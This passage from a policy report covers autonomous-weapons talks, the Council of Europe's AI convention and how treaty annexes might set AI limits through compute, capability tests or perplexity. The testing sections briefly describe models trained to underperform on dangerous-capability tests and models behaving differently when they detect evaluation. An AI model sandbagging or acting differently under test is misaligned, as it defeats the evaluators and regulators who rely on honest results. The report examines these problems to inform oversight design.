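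Several paragraphs of the report use "must" instead. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" only reflects each state's existing obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the report does not fully reflect the progress states had made but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations. That seems fair. The definition and the two-tier structure are useful to treaty drafters, but as rules the elements would require little beyond what a careful army would already say it does.

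### What governments want

The parties met a week after the report to prepare for November's review conference. Their statements in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* show that they had different understandings of what they had agreed to.

Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It said that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI, that such weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

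The United States was warmer about the report and praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement. It asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings, so that experts could work out how existing law applies. It also asked for voluntary exchanges about national practice, but not for a treaty. At the November conference it favoured non-binding norms, according to Jurist, a legal news site.

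China said it supports the continuous development of rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to all. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would affect almost no real systems. A weapon had to have several features at once, including that nobody could stop it after launch and that it killed indiscriminately, and few armies would want such a weapon.

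Britain, France and Germany stand between these governments and the ones that want a treaty quickly. France and Germany were among seven European states that proposed the two-tier approach in 2022, which included a ban on weapons that operate completely outside human control. In September 2026 France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work with others on any mandate that could win consensus. It wanted experts to examine questions the elements leave open, such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review and how far a system may change its own mission parameters. Britain wanted to build on the report and keep broad support, but did not say whether the outcome should be binding.

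Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Austria argued that more discussion would not settle the questions left open in September, because governments would make the necessary choices only when working towards a definite result. The ICRC also wants a treaty that includes its two additional rules.

The level of support for a binding instrument depends on what counts as support. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from the middle of the November conference. The 98 states are about half of the UN's members, but according to Jurist, they include states that were only open to negotiating a binding text.

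On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution that called on the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. An instrument can be a set of voluntary guidelines, so a state could vote for the resolution without supporting a treaty. The request was still stronger than the previous year's resolution, which Stop Killer Robots (2025) criticised for merely supporting the expert group's existing work.

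### The mandate of November 2026

Two drafts outlined a possible negotiating mandate. The seven states proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, finishing a day late. Jurist reports that the conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The group is then to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties kept Schialer's two years but dropped the commitment to a protocol.

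The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the group now has to produce an instrument rather than elements of one. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the mandate a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding text. Løvold reports that before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not commit them to a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

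Leaving the legal form open will probably make the drafting harder. In the paragraph deleted in September, delegations could not choose between "shall" and "should" without knowing whether the text would be binding. Some governments will accept demanding language only in a voluntary text, while others will make concessions only for a binding one, so both have reason to hold back until the form is clear.

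The reluctant states have also given up very little. In 2028 the parties will decide by consensus again, so the United States or Russia can spend two years shaping the text and then refuse to make it a protocol. They could have done the same under Schialer's draft, because a mandate to negotiate a protocol does not oblige anyone to adopt it. But a government that had agreed to write a protocol would have found a refusal more awkward to explain.

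### Staying or leaving

Governments that want binding rules have long disagreed about where to make them. When Guterres asked states for their views in 2024, some wanted to continue only within the convention, while others preferred the General Assembly or another forum, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. At the September preparatory meeting, South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned that moving them elsewhere would deepen divisions. South Korea and India also opposed parallel talks.

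They have a strong argument because the states developing the most advanced autonomous weapons belong to the convention, and those states' officers and lawyers know what a rule would mean in practice. Some states might also find a protocol easier to accept than a separate treaty. The Ottawa treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances", so it would have required Finland and Poland to fight without them in a war against Russia, which uses them. A protocol that bound its parties only towards each other would not put them in that position.

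However, the convention's parties have not adopted a protocol since 2003, and the governments most able to build autonomous weapons can block the next one. Waiting also makes a ban harder for armies to accept. They gave up little when the convention banned blinding lasers, but they are already buying autonomous weapons, and each year they train more soldiers to use them and make more plans that depend on them.

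Panama raised an option between staying within the convention and leaving it. Under article 8, a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol and invite all states, so opponents could not prevent talks from starting. But the conference would still have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the convention, so opponents could veto it at that stage.

The General Assembly can act without consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on a treaty to regulate the arms trade at a UN conference. Five days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020, but the United States and Russia remain outside the treaty. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging precedent, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A vote of 163 to 5 suggests that a similar step on autonomous weapons might have enough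 support, but some of the 163 governments voted for talks within the convention because they did not want them held elsewhere.

The value of a treaty without the great powers depends on its purpose. Partial membership helps protect civilians, because a state that gives up a weapon cannot harm anyone with it, whatever Russia does, and companies may stop making a weapon that most countries refuse to buy. But a treaty among Austria, Brazil and New Zealand would do almost nothing to prevent a flash war between automated forces, since that risk is mainly between the countries with the most capable forces.

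Autonomous weapons also fit the Ottawa model less well than mines did. Many generals already doubted that anti-personnel mines were worth the trouble, but they expect autonomy to matter more each year, especially where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator. A government can count its mines and destroy them in public, but autonomy may be a software setting on a drone it is allowed to keep, so other governments would find it difficult to check whether it had given autonomy up.

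These considerations support using the two years, because the great powers are taking part and a text they helped to write may influence them even if it is voluntary. They do not support another extension in 2028. States that want a treaty could prepare for a refusal by agreeing among themselves on the rules the elements lack, particularly the ban on targeting people. Norway did not wait for the convention's parties to finish their work on cluster munitions, and the Oslo treaty had been in force for more than a year when that work collapsed.

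## The Council of Europe's AI convention and the ways to extend it

Governments have negotiated one binding treaty specifically on AI, but it has not entered into force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, also took part in the talks, but China and India did not.

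The convention's purpose is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no rules specifically on catastrophic risks, though a disaster caused by AI would affect the right to life. Its preamble notes its "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues, so protocols on particular risks could in principle be added to it.

### Principles and the duty to assess risks

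The Council of Europe's treaty (2024) contains seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. For most of them, each party must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), existing laws can be enough, and the treaty creates no new human rights. A state with strong laws on privacy and discrimination may therefore have to change little.

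The rules on remedies are more specific. Suppose a city in Bersk, one of the imaginary states from earlier sections, uses an AI system to decide who gets social housing. Bersk must ensure that rejected applicants can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority.

Article 16 requires parties to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must consider the severity and likelihood of harm and continue throughout a system's life. They must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes. The treaty does not specify what a test should measure or what result should stop a release.

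Each party must also assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. The party itself decides which uses are incompatible with human rights, and it may choose a milder response. A government that considers a ban and decides against it has complied.

### What the treaty covers

Article 3 treats five kinds of activity differently:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Public authorities, and companies acting for them | The convention applies in full |
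| Other private companies | Each party must address the risks, but chooses how |
| Protection of national security | A party does not have to apply the convention |
| Research on systems not yet available for use | Outside the convention, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National defence | Outside the convention |

A party can either apply the convention's principles and duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time. Norway and the EU chose to apply the convention's duties, which the EU will do through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. These declarations appear in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database.

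The second option can require very little, because the explanatory report allows voluntary measures. If Ardia applies the full duties to its banks and Bersk relies on a code of conduct that its banks wrote, both may be complying. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that this lack of clarity makes the law less predictable, which matters more because private companies play a large part in AI. CAIDP, a group that campaigns on AI policy, was disappointed that the negotiators' text did not fully cover systems used in the private sector.

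The national security exemption has also drawn criticism. ECNL (2023), which works on the law governing civil society groups, objected to a blanket exemption during the negotiations. It pointed out that human rights treaties already let states restrict rights for security reasons, provided that the restriction has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. Under the final text, exempt activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, but a government can spare its security services the convention's risk assessments and oversight. The convention still covers ordinary policing and the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses.

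For the most dangerous systems, the research exemption may matter more. A developer could lose control of a model, or thieves could steal it, before anyone outside the company had used it. The exemption ends if testing could interfere with human rights, which arguably covers tests that might endanger lives. But the treaty does not say who decides this, or how likely the harm must be. It is also unclear whether a company makes a model "available for use" by giving it only to its own staff. Even where the exemption applies, article 25 requires parties to share relevant information about significant risks, including those that arise in research, though only "as appropriate".

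### How the convention can grow

The convention has no annexes and no article on protocols. An early Council of Europe draft of the preamble mentioned "further binding or non-binding instruments" for specific sectors. The final version mentions only "further instruments", which allows either kind without requiring one.

Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties will review how it works. The conference can consider additions and amendments, recommend how to interpret the text, and help settle disputes. Parties must report to it within two years of joining. Its recommendations are not binding, and only the Committee of Ministers can adopt amendments. The Committee represents all 46 member states of the Council of Europe, whether or not they have joined the convention.

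Under article 28, an amendment goes through these steps:

1. A party, the conference or the Committee of Ministers proposes it.
2. The conference gives its opinion, unless the proposal was its own.
3. The Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve it.
4. Every party must accept it.
5. It takes effect on the thirtieth day after the last acceptance.

If the convention had 20 parties and 19 accepted an amendment on testing, Corvia, the remaining party, could block it for all of them by doing nothing. The default rules of treaty law would instead let the amendment take effect among the 19. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says the aim is for the convention to develop uniformly. It adds that the procedure is mainly for minor procedural and technical changes, and that states could make major changes through amending protocols.

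An amending protocol changes the text of the parent treaty, so it usually needs acceptance from all or most of the parties. This can take years. A protocol to modernise the Council of Europe's data protection convention opened for signature in October 2018 and had still not entered into force seven years later. An additional protocol leaves the parent treaty as it is. The AI convention does not mention additional protocols, but the Council of Europe does not need a clause allowing them, because it regularly adds protocols to its treaties. On 15 May 2026, for example, the Committee of Ministers adopted an additional protocol to the convention on money laundering, according to the Council of Europe's treaty office.

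An additional protocol is therefore the realistic way to add strict duties. Corvia could not veto it by refusing to ratify. But the Committee of Ministers would normally have to adopt the text by a two-thirds majority, and the 27 EU countries among its 46 members could block it if they voted together. The United States and Japan would have no vote at that stage.

The 11 states outside the Council of Europe that helped write the convention can join by signing and ratifying it. Any other non-member, such as China, India or Singapore, must wait until the convention is in force and then be invited by the Committee of Ministers, which needs the parties' unanimous consent. The United States could therefore keep China out if it ratified. A party can leave with only about three months' notice.

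### The risk assessment method

The Council of Europe has also published HUDERIA, a method for the kind of assessment that article 16 requires. The name is short for "human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment". According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, the Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and the first set of detailed materials a year later.

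The method has four parts. To apply it to its housing system, the city in Bersk would first analyse the context: what the system is for, what data it uses and what could go wrong. If past officials had discriminated against a minority, a system trained on their decisions might do the same. The city would estimate how serious the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether anyone could reverse it, and how likely it was. If the risk was low, the city could stop there or do only a light assessment.

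Otherwise it would consult the people affected, such as housing applicants. It would then assess the possible harms in more detail and write a plan to reduce them, including ways for applicants to obtain a remedy. It would repeat parts of the process when the system or its surroundings changed.

HUDERIA resembles a technical annex but does not bind the parties as an annex would. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes the method as guidance without legal effect, which parties may use in whole, in part or not at all. Nor is it meant as an aid to interpreting the convention. Bersk could use a different method, or no set method, as long as it met the duties in article 16.

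Because of this status, a committee can revise the guidance without asking any parliament to ratify it, and governments and companies can use it before the treaty is in force. But they can also skip any step they find inconvenient. The method helps users judge a risk but leaves each of them to decide how much risk is acceptable, so it cannot replace the tiers that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose.

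The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) lists the 2026 and 2027 tasks of the committee responsible for the convention. They include guidelines for public bodies that buy AI, templates for assessments and a study of AI trends. A protocol is not on the list, but the committee may propose new standards, so it could still suggest one.

### Ratification

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. So far it has one, from the EU, which ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had given its consent in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026).

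Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In late October the Dutch database still listed 21 signatories and one ratification:

| | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe members (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
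| Other states (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |
| International organisation (1) | European Union, which has ratified |

The United Kingdom, France and Norway have not ratified the treaty, and France has not signed it in its own name. Some websites nonetheless report that the treaty is already in force. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) carries an August 2025 update that gives 1 November 2025 as the starting date and lists all three countries among the states that had ratified.

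The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. No EU country has signed separately, presumably because the EU joined on behalf of them all. The three will therefore probably come from the 15 members in the table. In April 2026 Moldova, Canada and Israel reported that they were trying to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). If they all ratified, the convention would still need two more member states, because Canada and Israel are not members.

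The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins with the fifth ratification. If that ratification came on 15 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May, almost 32 months after it opened for signature. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention had the same entry condition and took 31 months, so the delay so far is not unusual.

### How the cybercrime treaties have grown

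The cybercrime convention, signed in Budapest in November 2001, is also the best guide to how the AI convention might develop. It requires parties to criminalize hacking, computer fraud and similar acts, and to help each other investigate them. As with the AI convention, every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. The parties have instead extended the cybercrime convention through two additional protocols.

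The first protocol covers racist and xenophobic material online. Negotiators had considered covering this material in the convention itself, but some governments objected that this would restrict free speech, so the negotiators moved it to a protocol. The protocol opened for signature in January 2003 and entered into force in March 2006. The United States joined the convention but not this protocol, because its constitution protects much of the speech concerned. It might have rejected the convention too if the convention had covered this material.

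The protocol opened more than a year before its parent convention entered into force. Governments that want a protocol to the AI convention can therefore start drafting one before the missing ratifications arrive.

The second protocol makes it easier to obtain electronic evidence from abroad. Suppose police in Ardia want to know who owns an email account hosted by a company in Bersk. Traditionally, they would ask Bersk's authorities for help, which can take months. Under the protocol, they can ask the company directly for the owner's details, unless Bersk has opted out of that article. The protocol also has rules on emergencies, joint investigations and data protection. Negotiations began in 2017 and the protocol opened for signature in May 2022, but three years later it still lacked the five ratifications it needed to enter into force.

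The parties have also kept the convention current in a simpler way, through guidance notes in which their committee explains how the 2001 text applies to newer threats such as ransomware. The AI convention's conference could use its recommendations in the same way, although guidance can only clarify duties that the treaty already contains.

The United Nations took a different approach in its own cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Article 62 provides for protocols, but the conference can consider adopting one only once the convention has at least 60 parties, while the convention needs only 40 ratifications to enter into force. The conference must first seek consensus. If that fails, it can adopt a protocol by two-thirds of the parties present and voting, which would be 40 parties if 60 took part. A protocol binds only the states that ratify it.

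The minimum prevents a small group of early members from adopting a protocol before most governments have joined. This matters to states that fear a protocol would criminalize more kinds of online speech, an issue that had already divided the negotiators. Drafting can still begin before the minimum is met. The resolution that adopted the convention provided for talks on a protocol about further offences to start about two years later, so a text could be ready well before the conference can vote on it.

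A high minimum would be a serious drawback for an AI treaty if the danger was urgent. It also counts all states equally, so sixty parties would meet the condition even if none was a leading AI developer, and ten would fall short even if they included every leading developer.

### Whether the convention is a good base

The case for building on the convention is mostly practical. The convention already has an agreed definition of AI, a duty to assess risks and a planned conference. Its signatories include the United States and the United Kingdom, and the Council of Europe knows how to negotiate protocols. A new UN framework would have to create all of this. The Budapest Convention, which has about 80 parties, many of them outside Europe, also shows that a European treaty can spread.

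Russia rejected the Budapest Convention and China never joined. Both supported a UN treaty instead, and governments now have two cybercrime conventions with overlapping rules. The same could happen with AI. Villalobos and Maas prefer a separate global convention partly to avoid rival blocs, and the accession rule makes it hard for the Council of Europe's treaty to become that convention. South Korea and Egypt told the April 2026 meeting that they regard the Council of Europe's treaty as a valuable reference, and a government can use it as one without accepting any of its duties.

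The exemptions are a further limit. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the treaty has to be read as a product of the Council of Europe, because that setting affected how it covers public authorities and private companies. The defence exemption also comes from that setting. The Council's founding statute excludes national defence from its work, so a protocol could not easily extend the convention to defence. Military AI would need another forum, such as the talks on autonomous weapons. But a protocol could cover private companies and unreleased models, because its parties would be free to accept wider duties than the convention imposes.

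The convention therefore looks like a reasonable base for protocols on matters such as surveillance, discrimination or AI in elections, where a group of democracies can protect its own citizens without China. It is a weak base for limits on the most dangerous systems, because those limits need the main AI powers to take part. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, and its present government opposes global rules.

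### What a protocol on one risk would add

A protocol on AI that could help someone make a biological weapon illustrates how much is missing. Such a weapon could kill large numbers of people, so the subject fits the convention's concern with human rights. But the protocol would have to go beyond the convention on almost every practical point:

| | Convention | Possible protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Private developers | Each party chooses how to address the risks | The same duties in every party |
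| Unreleased models | Mostly outside | Covered from the start of training |
| Assessment | Each party chooses a method | Common tests, with a required response to a dangerous result |
| Verification | National oversight bodies and reports to the conference | Access for evaluators from outside the country |
| Changes | Every party must accept them | A faster procedure for technical rules |
| New members | Invitation, with the parties' unanimous consent | Open to any state that accepts the duties |

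Suppose a company in Ardia is training a model, and a common test shows that the model gives a novice substantial help with growing a dangerous virus. Under the convention, Ardia should have some system for noticing and reducing this risk, unless the research exemption applies. Under the protocol, the company would have to pause training, protect the model's weights from theft and tell Ardia's regulator within a set number of days. The regulator would inform the other parties, and outside evaluators would repeat the test before training could resume.

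The national security exemption would need careful drafting. If the protocol copied it, Ardia could declare the model a security project and avoid the evaluators. If the protocol had no exemption, governments with secret research on biological defence would probably refuse to join. As a compromise, the protocol could let a party keep the details of a test secret but require it to run the test and report that it had done so. The other parties would have to trust the report or agree on a small group of evaluators with security clearance.

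Open membership would break with the Council of Europe's usual practice, which lets states join a protocol only if they are also parties to the convention. Under that practice, a state such as China would first have to join the convention, which requires the consent of every party. The drafters would also have to choose a condition for entry into force. If the protocol required five ratifications, as the convention does, it could enter into force without any state that hosts a leading developer. If it required those states to join first, each would have a veto, as Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol. The drafters could instead have the testing and reporting duties begin after five ratifications, and the duty to pause training begin only once the main developers' governments had joined.

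## Setting AI limits in an annex: what to measure and who may change it

An annex on dangerous AI systems would have to define which systems it covers. Chemical annexes can name molecules and set limits in tonnes. An AI annex could name models, but developers replace these within months, so existing laws and proposals mostly set a threshold on something measurable. The main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, its results on tests of dangerous abilities, and its general performance.

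| Measure | What it captures | How others can check it | How a developer can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The resources that go into a model | Inspect chips, power use and training records | Use more efficient methods, or add abilities in ways the count omits |
| Dangerous capabilities | Particular harmful abilities | Test the model | Hide an ability, or test for it badly |
| General performance | Overall ability | Score all models on the same unseen material | Worsen the score on purpose, or improve abilities the score omits |

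### Counting computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in an annex, such as how many people use it.

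The threshold is in article 51 of the Act, but the Commission can change it more easily than states can change most treaty annexes. The Commission adopts a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other thresholds. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Proposals for international agreements mostly set lower thresholds, between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest of these is 10,000 times the lowest, which suggests that people know little about how much training makes a model dangerous.

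The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose deals with this by using computing power only to select which models are audited. If a model's training exceeded the threshold, auditors would examine the model, the company's information security and its risk management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Computing power suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Large training runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count.

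Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use computing power as the limit itself. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, a likely cause of human extinction. Their draft would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades:

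| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other run above 10²² FLOP | Only with advance notice and the approval of both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would ban new models on that scale. The separate limit on further training means developers can't keep improving old models indefinitely. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more computing capacity than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At their full rated speed, 16 chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a secret run above the limit would be very slow.

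### What a fixed threshold misses

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Suppose the amount needed falls threefold every year, and an annex sets a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP because models trained with that much can do something dangerous. After *t* years, a developer can produce the same ability with:

**Computing power needed = 10²⁵ ÷ 3ᵗ**

| Time since the parties chose the limit | Reduction | FLOP needed for the same ability | Share of the limit |
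|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |
| 16 months | 4.3-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 23% |
| 5 years | 243-fold | 4.1 × 10²² | 0.4% |

The annex does not cover dangerous models trained with an amount of compute between the figure in the third column and 10²⁵. An adjustment under the ozone protocol usually takes effect after a six-month wait, while a shipping amendment takes effect at least 16 months after adoption. Under the shipping procedure, a limit that suited the methods in use when the parties adopted it would therefore be more than four times too high by the time it took effect. Negotiators would have to set the limit for the methods they expected 16 months later.

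Over five years, the same trend would also make the rule on 16 chips ineffective. An ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, or two years on those chips, would take only three days on them. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into more efficient training. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but without them people could eventually train dangerous AI on ordinary home computers, and governments could hardly monitor all of those.

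The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper from October, gathers estimates that mostly fall between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold. These estimates agree fairly well, but each has a wide margin of error. Over five years, Ho and colleagues' range implies a reduction of between 18-fold and about 10,000-fold. Direct comparisons of individual models vary even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds reductions from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median near tenfold, but describes this method as quite unreliable.

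Progress is also less even than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to one design change, the switch to the transformer, which modern language models use. It also finds that small models gained far less than large ones. A threshold could therefore work for several years and then become badly outdated after a single discovery.

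### Computing power after the initial training

Developers first pretrain a model by teaching it to predict large amounts of text. They then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. According to SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science*, OpenAI used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. For 18 months, OpenAI's improvements came from reinforcement learning, so a threshold that counted only pretraining would have missed all of them.

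An annex can close this gap by counting all the training a model receives. The AI Act does this, and its preamble expressly includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. But developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, and training thresholds don't count the computing power this uses. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that such methods will make regulation more diffuse, and recommends more transparency and a search for new technical bottlenecks that regulators could use.

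Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. This may push regulators to raise it. The AI Act is meant for models about as capable as the most advanced ones, so as these improve, the Commission could reasonably exempt models that have become ordinary. A treaty against a particular danger would have to lower its threshold instead, because the danger doesn't shrink when more people can produce it. An annex should therefore state which of these purposes its threshold serves, or the parties will disagree even about whether to raise or lower it.

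### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A limit based on tests of a model's abilities would not go out of date as training became more efficient. If a model can help a novice make a virus, it fails the test however little computing power went into it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test, in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Some developers already specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards.

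Suppose an annex allows a model to raise novices' success rate by at most 10 percentage points. In a trial with 100 novices in each group, 10 succeed without the model and 30 with it. The measured increase is 20 points, but with groups of this size the true increase could plausibly be from 9 to 31 points, so the developer could argue that its model might be within the limit. A larger trial would narrow that range but would take longer and cost more.

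Most tests are less direct than this. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can also change the result considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, concluded that testing was not on track to do what governments and companies expected of it.

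Some of these weaknesses make evasion easier. A developer that tests its own model has little reason to search for the question that reveals a dangerous ability. It could also train the model to do badly on such questions, in a way that a little further training would undo. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Outside testers could catch some of this if they could examine the model's inner workings and retrain it, but companies and governments tightly restrict that access. Scholefield and colleagues expect that a safety institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. The parties would then have to trust each other's results.

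Another difficulty is that the main tests happen after training, when a dangerous model may already exist and someone could steal it. Testing at intervals during training would reduce this risk, and a computing threshold could determine which runs need it.

One response to uncertain tests is to put the burden of proof on the developer, an idea Scholefield and colleagues attribute to Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. A company would have to show that its model was safe, as operators must in other dangerous industries. This would stop companies from benefiting when a test is inconclusive. But nobody can yet prove that an advanced model is safe, so a strict version of this rule would amount to a ban on advanced models. Governments might accept that for a few extreme systems, but they are unlikely to accept it for every model above the EU's threshold.

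### General performance and the perplexity proposal

A score for general performance could cover abilities that nobody has thought to test. But ordinary AI tests become less useful as models approach the maximum score. In 2020 the best model scored 43.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, according to Understanding AI. By 2025 GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, close to the practical maximum, which is about 93% because some questions contain errors. The *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* avoids this problem by placing many tests on one scale of difficulty, so harder tests can replace old ones. Under a treaty, the parties would have to negotiate which tests to include.

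In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that needs no exam questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model divides text into pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

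**Loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ**

**Perplexity = e^loss**

Better predictions give a lower loss. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

A passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Pachocki expected major new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they would be. The same passage predicts that models will increasingly notice when someone is testing them, which is a reason to prefer a measure that does not depend on observing their behaviour.

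OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, all of which an annex would have to settle.

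A company cannot get around a perplexity limit by training more efficiently, as it can with a limit on computing power. If it finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with a third of the computing power, the perplexity stays the same. A perplexity limit would therefore avoid much of the decay in the worked example.

It does not avoid all of it, because perplexity describes the model before reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. OpenAI's models illustrate the problem. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149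 for general capability. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's reply, gives more of the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

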